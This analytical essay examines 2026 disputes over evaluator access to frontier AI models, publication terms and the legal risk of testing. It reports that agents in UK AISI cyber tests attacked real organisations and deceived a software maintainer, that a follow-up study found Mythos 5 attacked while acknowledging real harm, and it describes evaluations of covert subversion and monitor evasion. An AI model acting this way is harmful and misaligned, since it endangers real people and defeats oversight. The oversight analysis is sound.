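The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that companies use to block cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and deceived people in the process. The project's maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

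Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs. A single agent took most of the 17 actions in one sustained effort, so the difference between the two companies' models is less certain than it appears from the totals.

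The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute told the company about the incident on 3 August, and both published accounts the next day. If OpenAI had not heard about it earlier, it had little time to argue over the wording.

OpenAI thanked the institute and said it looked forward to working with it again. It also stressed that people using its products would not encounter the model in the configuration the institute had tested. It said it would review its approach to outside testing in the following weeks, including how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. After such a review, OpenAI could give evaluators more limited access without refusing any of them.

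Reporters covered the story immediately. Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and Scientific American wrote of a growing problem of control. OpenAI received a considerable share of the bad press even though its models were responsible for little of the bad behaviour, partly because a second tester, Irregular, had reported an incident with OpenAI's models in the same week.

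Much of the bad news was about the institute itself. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Errors in some task instructions led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, and the institute had never told them to leave outsiders alone. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks, and it planned to have METR review the incident independently.

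These admissions make the case harder to interpret, because a company that withdrew access after August might have disliked the publicity or might have doubted that the institute could run dangerous tests safely. OpenAI could have had such doubts without any publicity, since the institute told it what had happened before telling the public.

### The models that the institute did not receive

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September. The following week the Financial Times reported that the institute had not tested the model before its release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper claimed that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic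 skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

Until then Anthropic had given the institute generous access, including pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, which AISI tested for a tendency to sabotage safety research. In April the institute had also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

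Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left the institute out. It came closest to giving a reason in its announcement of Mythos 5.1, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said there that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. The announcement does not mention the institute or its August report.

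The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Kelly (2026) understood it to cover the models released that week (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior official told Politico that the government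 wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official defended putting the US first "because they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg, so neither company gave a reason of its own for holding back the September models.

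On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph, and was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

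### Why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1

The argument that bad publicity discouraged access is based on the order of events and the contrast between the companies. Anthropic's model had behaved much worse in July, and Anthropic then withheld its next model, while OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, Bloomberg reported. ENISA had only begun testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, so it cannot have embarrassed Anthropic with its results. A rule against giving Mythos 5.1 to foreign bodies would explain both exclusions. In the week of the Financial Times story, Anthropic also released a review of four incidents in which its own models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. Companies often prefer to break bad news themselves, but Anthropic was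 evidently not trying to keep such incidents out of the news.

Anthropic has said nothing in public to suggest that concern about containment kept it from giving the institute access to Mythos 5.1, although such concern would have been reasonable. The model was a newer version of the one that had caused most of the trouble, and the institute had only just begun repairing its procedures. But a worried company could have asked for a closed network or insisted on leaving its filters on instead of refusing altogether. OpenAI had the same information about the institute's mistakes. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra with the filters off, but it had another AI system simulate the whole scenario so that the model could not reach anything real. That arrangement was also available to Anthropic.

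Timing is an even weaker explanation. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra in roughly the same weeks, even though it had to investigate the incident during August and had cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Anthropic also found time before the launch for American testers.

American policy would explain most of the facts. In June, a month before the incident, Washington imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 that cut off foreign users. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that even some existing customers had to wait for the government's approval. The wording of Anthropic's September announcement also points to the government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more of the same because he thought Washington increasingly treated its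 lead in AI as a security asset. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Both attributed the decision to politics between the two countries and gave the August report no role.

Two facts don't fit this explanation easily. First, the official said the policy covered every new frontier model, yet the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with that model, or the government was stricter about Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Second, the institute was testing Mythos 5 in late July, so the June restrictions cannot have shut it out completely, and something changed between July and September.

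The incident may explain the change. An official worried about the security of American systems could have read the August report and concluded that a foreign agency should not run these models with their filters off before American agencies had examined them. The institute would then have lost access because it was open about the incident, even if Anthropic did not hold that against it. No official has given this as a reason, and the explanation on record would have applied equally without the incident.

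The best evidence against a lasting chilling effect is that the institute kept publishing damaging results after the reversal. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the new OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The next day, Constantin (2026) put the rate in a headline, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The timing of AISI's report suggests that the institute was not withholding results to keep companies happy.

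On 23 October the institute published a study of Anthropic's model, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the July test in simulation. The researchers found that Mythos 5 often decided, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The experiments required repeated use of Mythos 5, which suggests that Anthropic had not withdrawn the institute's existing access.

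Seventeen days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, with a section in its system card on testing by the institute. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the August report, it would have had even more reason to withhold Mythos 5.2. Instead, it stopped refusing access once the American request was no longer in place. Publicity may have made Anthropic more willing to go along with Washington in September, and this can't be ruled out because Anthropic hasn't commented, but any such effect lasted for one or two releases.

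### Access in December 2026

| Model | Release | Did the institute test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | Yes, with cyber filters off |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | Yes |
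| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | Unclear |

The institute has its access back in principle and has used it with at least one company, but it is less clear whether it has regained all the access it had before. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of Anthropic's system card. The institute's tests appear in the part on alignment, beside honesty and attempts to escape from test environments, while cybersecurity has a separate chapter. The list therefore shows that the institute examined the model's conduct, but not that it repeated the kind of hacking test that went wrong in July.

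It is unclear whether the institute tested GPT-6.2, OpenAI's first major release after the GPT-6 Astra findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out five weeks after the American reversal. If the institute did test the model, then OpenAI, like Anthropic, continued to give it access after the bad publicity. If it did not, the Astra headlines are a plausible reason, but so is a crowded release schedule.

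The institute could also have tested the withheld models once they were on sale, though this would have been a poor substitute for access before release. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 alongside Mythos 5.1.

### Irregular's similar accident

Irregular, the private security tester, also had an accident that month. It was running hacking exercises that it meant to keep offline, and it had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. In one exercise the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the evaluations and began repairs.

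Irregular's mistake was arguably worse than the institute's. The institute had chosen to leave internet access on, whereas Irregular believed it was off, and the break-in during Irregular's test succeeded. Irregular also reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same testing environment. Yet OpenAI treated the two testers alike. In its post of 4 August, it named and thanked both and promised to continue both partnerships. It also offered to contribute to a paper that Irregular was preparing on how to run such tests safely. In a statement carried by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular presented the discoveries as a reason for deeper investigation across the industry.

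A promise made on the day of the bad news is weak evidence of what OpenAI did afterwards. No one has publicly confirmed that Irregular tested the autumn models, or that any company dropped it. If Irregular kept its access to Anthropic's models through September, that would strengthen the political explanation, because Irregular had a similar failure and similar publicity but was not the subject of the White House's request.

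Irregular could not have recovered its position as the institute did, because the institute is a directorate of a government department and a minister took up its case with Washington. British diplomacy restored the institute's access, but that access is still voluntary. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the September refusal that a body relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and he wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

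### What the British and American institutes publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no single rule about publication. It named the model and gave results in its reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra and in its incident report. Companies publish some of its other findings in their system cards, where they control the surrounding text. When AISI compared open and closed models, it named two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but described the closed models only as a group released four to seven months earlier. In its first year, it reported on four large language models from major companies without naming them.

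Anonymous results protect companies from bad publicity, but they weaken the incentive to improve. A reader who learns that one of four unnamed models has poor safeguards can't avoid that model, and the company that made it loses no customers.

Other results stay private. The AI Security Institute wrote in its account of its first year that it aims to report back to companies before they release a model, and that it handles what they share under government rules for commercially sensitive information. It gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name and limits knowledge of them to staff who need it. At the time, it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might concern national security. A lack of published results from the institute is therefore as hard to interpret as it is from Apollo and METR.

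Before it receives a model, the institute writes and approves its experiments, a draft of the report and the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. It does this to save time when a release is close, but the early draft also gives some protection against softened reports, because it is harder to leave out an awkward test later without colleagues noticing.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works under voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews too. The announcement of the 2024 agreements did not include their text, and the confidentiality terms of the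 later ones do not appear to be public either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company may read a report in advance, remove material from it or block it.

The agreements have allowed some publication. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published test results for two named models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Since then the centre's most prominent public reports have been on Chinese models, which it can test without the developers' consent. In September, Ruberry noted growing concern about the secrecy of the Trump administration's framework for AI security.

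A company that feared headlines would thus have had some reason to welcome the White House's request. It moved the first look at the company's models from an institute that had just reported 19 embarrassing actions to agencies that might publish nothing. The public would probably have learned less, and the tests might have been less thorough. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, called Anthropic's decision in September a "worrying precedent" and judged that the British institute had more capacity overall than the American one.

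## The terms for evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The UK institute recovered its access partly because a minister could lobby Washington for it. METR, Apollo and other nonprofits have no minister to lobby for them, so what they may see and publish depends on the contracts they sign. Those contracts changed in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, after a summer of alarming incidents, both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Bad publicity had apparently led to deeper access rather than discouraging it, but the companies also bargained hard over what the evaluators could publish.

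### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

Much of what outsiders know about the older terms comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a post that includes excerpts from the company's agreements. Evaluators could use their work for non-commercial research and academic publication if they did not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance permission. They also needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the clause it printed did not limit the review to those grounds, and would not have prevented OpenAI from withholding approval because a report was embarrassing.

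The broad definition of confidential information covered unreleased models, everything those models produced, and any work an evaluator created using them. A model, or an individual version or snapshot of one, counted as unreleased if the general public did not have it on the date the evaluator proposed to publish.

Suppose an evaluator tests a snapshot in May and finds that it deceives its users. OpenAI retrains the model and releases the repaired version in June. The May snapshot is never released, so its outputs stay confidential and the evaluator needs permission to describe the fault. Another excerpt exempted research results obtained from the public version, but the repaired model would probably pass the test. If OpenAI were worried enough to cancel the release, the evaluator would need permission to publish any of its results. These terms make it easiest for a company to keep private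 the findings that most changed its plans. Apollo advised against deploying an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and the public learned of this because Anthropic chose to publish it.

Evaluators could not freely explain the restrictions either, because one excerpt made the terms of the agreement confidential too. An evaluator who thought its access was too narrow would have needed OpenAI's consent to say so in any detail. Another excerpt ended most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Under that limit, an evaluator could have discussed in December 2026 what it had learned about o1, but by then the model was mainly of historical interest.

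OpenAI used these powers less harshly than it could have. It approved Apollo's report on o1, which led to some of the worst headlines of 2024, as well as reports on GPT-5 by METR and Irregular. It also offered to pay every outside evaluator, though some declined, and said that no payment depended on the results. But its contracts did not require this restraint, so an evaluator drafting a harsh report could rely only on OpenAI's past conduct.

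### The promises of September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems made these arrangements much more widely known. Fear of catastrophic risk from AI had captured public attention, as NPR later put it, and the heads of both companies responded with promises about outside evaluation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed that they should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's.

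Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In Anthropic's wording, the accord's pledge on outside evaluation requires a company to have an evaluator but doesn't guarantee that evaluator any particular level of access or the right to publish. Altman had promised much more, and the difference became important in November.

OpenAI described how it thinks outside assessment should work in a document published on 22 September by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the document's four areas of work and seven principles. Much of the document concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, such as training a model or using it inside the company. Assessors would check whether the evidence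 supported the argument and whether staff had kept to its conditions. They would also look for training methods that reward deception. The company would have time to fix any problems the assessors found before the public heard about them, and it could ask for redactions. OpenAI therefore treated "editorial independence" as compatible with an embargo and with cuts to the evidence.

Bad publicity seems to have widened access here. Before September, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model for days or weeks. Within ten weeks of Altman's promise, both companies had agreed to let evaluators work on their premises and examine material from earlier in development. Neither company was legally required to do this, and the promises came when public anxiety was highest.

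However, the bad news about the Hugging Face attack came from the incident itself, not from an evaluator's failed test. A company can invite evaluators in to restore trust after its own model misbehaves, but it has less reason to do so when the trouble came from an evaluator's report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If so, the remedy was more outside evaluation. The September promises are good evidence that alarm about AI can increase access, but weaker evidence of what happens after an evaluator publishes an adverse finding.

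The companies also had other reasons to make promises. They were competing with each other for a reputation for safety, the White House was asking for commitments, and both companies were preparing for stock-market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars or more. Publicity probably contributed to some of this pressure. Some of the change had also begun earlier, since METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, with unpublished evidence, for about a year when Amodei made his promise.

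### The bargaining over publication

The promises left open who would decide what counted as a key finding or a secret. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks, who declined to be named.

The companies' reason, according to these people, was fear for their trade secrets. An embedded evaluator learns how a company trains its models and might later work inside a competitor. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such measures could protect secrets without affecting the published report, but staff may speak less candidly to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. The ban on working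 at two companies would also be hard on such a small field, and evaluators would lose the chance to compare companies' practices directly.

A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can also be what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. This leads to arguments and redactions even when both sides act in good faith.

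Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The announcement came too soon after the story to have been a response to it, since six people were already working in Anthropic's offices on company-supplied equipment. Anthropic presented the arrangement as a way to help evaluators understand its systems as well as the company does. It wanted evaluators who held no shares in the company they were evaluating. It was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the victim of the OpenAI attack, about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator.

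Journalists emphasised different parts of the publication terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that the company could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both were right, because the contract treats conclusions differently from the evidence for them. The contract still gave METR's staff more freedom than the terms of an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, under which the company could have vetoed the whole text.

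Under the new terms, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk and could say whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

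Anthropic's explanation, that the material could help other developers move faster, is plausible here because evidence that AI has made a company's researchers much more productive would probably also show competitors how to do the same. But readers had to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Outside experts who might have interpreted it differently had little evidence to examine.

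Redacting the evidence did little to protect Anthropic from the alarm that followed, because journalists and campaigners could react to the conclusion alone. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that METR would work there too. OpenAI had probably agreed to most of the terms before METR's report appeared, but it did not pull out after seeing how an embedded evaluator's report could hurt a rival.

### OpenAI's four pilots

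OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first embedded evaluators. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The programme had rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and a disclosure period before publication. The four arrangements differed considerably in what the evaluators would do and whom they would report to.

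Apollo's team of six had four months to test four claims about whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers: that training had not encouraged this, that demanding tests did not bring it out, that it had not happened while staff used the models, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI offered selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, records from its monitoring systems, and conversations with some of its researchers. Apollo planned two public reports.

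OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from these reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far they limit a reader's ability to judge them. This is a gain for Apollo compared with the 2025 excerpts, since OpenAI now needs a reason other than embarrassment. But most of what an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so OpenAI will usually have a permissible reason to remove a passage it dislikes. A dispute over a redaction would depend on OpenAI's motive, which is hard for Apollo to prove.

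Apollo cannot publish something an OpenAI employee says in conversation on that person's word alone. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can look for independent proof, perhaps in the monitoring records, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

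There are sensible reasons for the rule. One employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company should be able to correct errors before publication. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of information that formal records omit. It may also expose the source, because OpenAI could often work out who had talked from the question Apollo asked, especially when Apollo could speak freely to only a short list of people. Employees outside that list can approach Apollo's team, according to NPR, but the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer with a serious complaint about the company is unlikely to continue on those terms.

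Transluce agreed to a shorter project, six weeks from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and the models' unedited reasoning traces. They can also read transcripts of past training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They may ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space, but Transluce is taking no other payment.

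Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, however harmless the details. This second restriction conceals the kind of risk that caused the alarm in September, which was about what a company's systems might do before the public used them. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its overseers, the public will not learn of it from the report unless OpenAI first releases the model or agrees to an exception.

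A redacted finding would still reach the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, because Transluce will give it the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. The committee can therefore compare what OpenAI removed with its reasons for removing it, which no outside reader can do. This is a useful check if the committee is willing to overrule management, but it does not help customers or regulators, who see only the public version.

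METR's main job is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. This kind of arrangement may well make models safer, but it puts less pressure on the company than a report written for the public.

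The publication terms that the evaluators and companies have made public compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What the company can block | What the evaluator can publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Any report, by withholding written approval | Under one excerpt, research results from the version released to the public |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Any non-public information | Its main conclusions about risk, the fact that Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
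| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence; anything learned only from staff that OpenAI will not confirm | Unfavourable findings that reveal nothing confidential, the effect of redactions, and any refusal to confirm |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Non-public information; all results about internal-only models | What access it requested and OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

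In all three of the 2026 arrangements, the evaluator has gained the right to say publicly what was withheld, known as disclosure of conditions. Apollo Research called OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. The right makes a heavily redacted report more informative, because readers know that something is missing and whether it mattered. It also makes narrow access less attractive to the company, which has to expect the evaluator to describe it. But if the evaluator says only that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and not what it was, readers have to guess whether the matter was trivial or alarming.

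Critics focused on the depth of access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She valued interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four groups could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what staff were worried about. Transluce itself warned that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

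OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Ahmad said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. These answers are reasonable for a first attempt, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Even so, by November OpenAI was presenting the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, and it did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. That promise, made in the weeks of greatest alarm, was for access like an employee's, which is much more than the accord asked for.

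Publicity therefore seems to have increased access at OpenAI, but by less than the promises suggested. The evaluators got more access than they had in August, including a view of training that they could not get by testing a finished model. A plausible reason for the shortfall is that public pressure was strongest when Altman made the promise and had weakened by the time the lawyers wrote the contracts. Security and secrecy could also explain the shortfall, because both become harder to manage when a company has to turn a general promise into specific permissions.

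### Apollo's complaint about its scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alexander Meinke, objected on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Researchers at Nightingale agreed that Apollo might not reach a definitive result.

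OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

The published terms don't settle who is right. OpenAI had offered "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, without saying how many. The plural suggests more than one model, which supports Apollo's side. But "selected" left the choice with OpenAI, which could believe it was keeping to the agreement while offering very little. Apollo's four claims are also much broader than the access Meinke described. An evaluator who has seen part of one model's training could find valuable evidence that this part rewarded subversion, but finding none would not show that training in general was safe. Narrow access is therefore a problem for OpenAI too if it hoped that the pilot would reassure people.

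Retaliation for Apollo's past findings is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI invited Apollo knowing its record, and the other evaluators also had narrow assignments. METR's first assessment covers one training run, and Transluce's covers selected tests. This pattern fits a general reluctance to let outsiders see much. That reluctance could come from fear of what all four groups might publish, which would be a broader chilling effect because the company would be limiting access before any adverse finding. It could equally come from fear of leaks, or from the staff time that four simultaneous pilots require. OpenAI hasn't given a reason, since it disputes that any narrowing took place.

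Apollo criticised OpenAI more than once without losing its place inside the company, at least in the first days after Meinke's latest complaint. Before that complaint, Apollo had said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and the pilot continued. On 4 December, EconoTimes still described the assessment as under way, with public reports to follow. Under the 2025 excerpts, which made the terms of the agreement confidential, Meinke might have needed permission to make the complaint.

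OpenAI also had a good reason not to remove Apollo just then. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that on 3 December the White House said six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Expelling an evaluator that week for complaining about access would have looked terrible, so in the payoff model the penalty for refusing was unusually high. Better evidence will come after the deadline, when fewer people are watching. Without having to announce it, OpenAI could then let the pilot expire, or keep Apollo on for the routine tests it has done since 2024 and give the deeper work to a less outspoken group.

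### Dismissals, subpoenas and the legal risk of testing

Employees take risks when they help evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over an accusation that they had shared confidential information with METR. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee who passes them to an outsider without permission has usually broken a contract, even if the outsider is a well-meaning nonprofit. But dismissals like these also give other researchers who are worried about safety, and who aren't sure which details are confidential, a strong reason to say nothing to METR.

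This makes the approved lists and the attestation rule in the November pilots more important. They give staff a permitted way to talk to evaluators, which is safer for them than an informal conversation. The drawback is that OpenAI knows who is on the list and takes part in conversations with anyone who isn't. An evaluator could therefore gain formal access while getting less candid information from employees, a loss that counting checkpoints and documents would not detect.

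The companies face legal risk as well. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

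A company can keep an adverse finding out of the newspapers by redacting the report, but a regulator with subpoena power can still demand the original. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts allowed an evaluator to make disclosures required by a law or court order, as long as it tried to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Test results may therefore become evidence even if no journalist ever sees them. They may also show that the company knew about a danger and when it knew, which can hurt it more in court than the danger itself.

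The payoff model from the first section illustrates this effect, again with invented numbers. The chance of an adverse finding was 0.4, and under complete secrecy the company expected a payoff of 2 from letting the evaluator in. If any adverse finding, published or not, also exposes the company to an expected legal loss of 6, its payoff under complete secrecy falls by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, to −0.4, and it refuses access even though the public would never learn of the finding. Any legal loss above 5 would have the same result. Confidentiality can reassure a company that fears bad press, but one that fears regulators and lawsuits needs some other inducement, such as legal protection for agreed tests or heavier consequences for refusing.

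*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than sixty interviews with people in the field. It found that after a data breach, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and tightly restricted who could read their conclusions, because the lawyers wanted to keep the findings out of litigation. The breached companies still hired investigators but learned less from them. An AI company worried about lawsuits could treat evaluators similarly, for instance by asking for spoken briefings or steering them away from questions whose answers it doesn't want on file.

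Legal pressure can also favour testing. The commission is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, and a company that tells customers its models are safe is in a better position if an independent group has checked. A company that refused all outside tests would have to explain why. A record of the faults that testing found may help a company's defence, but only if the company repaired them. The incentive to allow testing therefore depends partly on whether the company expects to act on the evaluator's findings.

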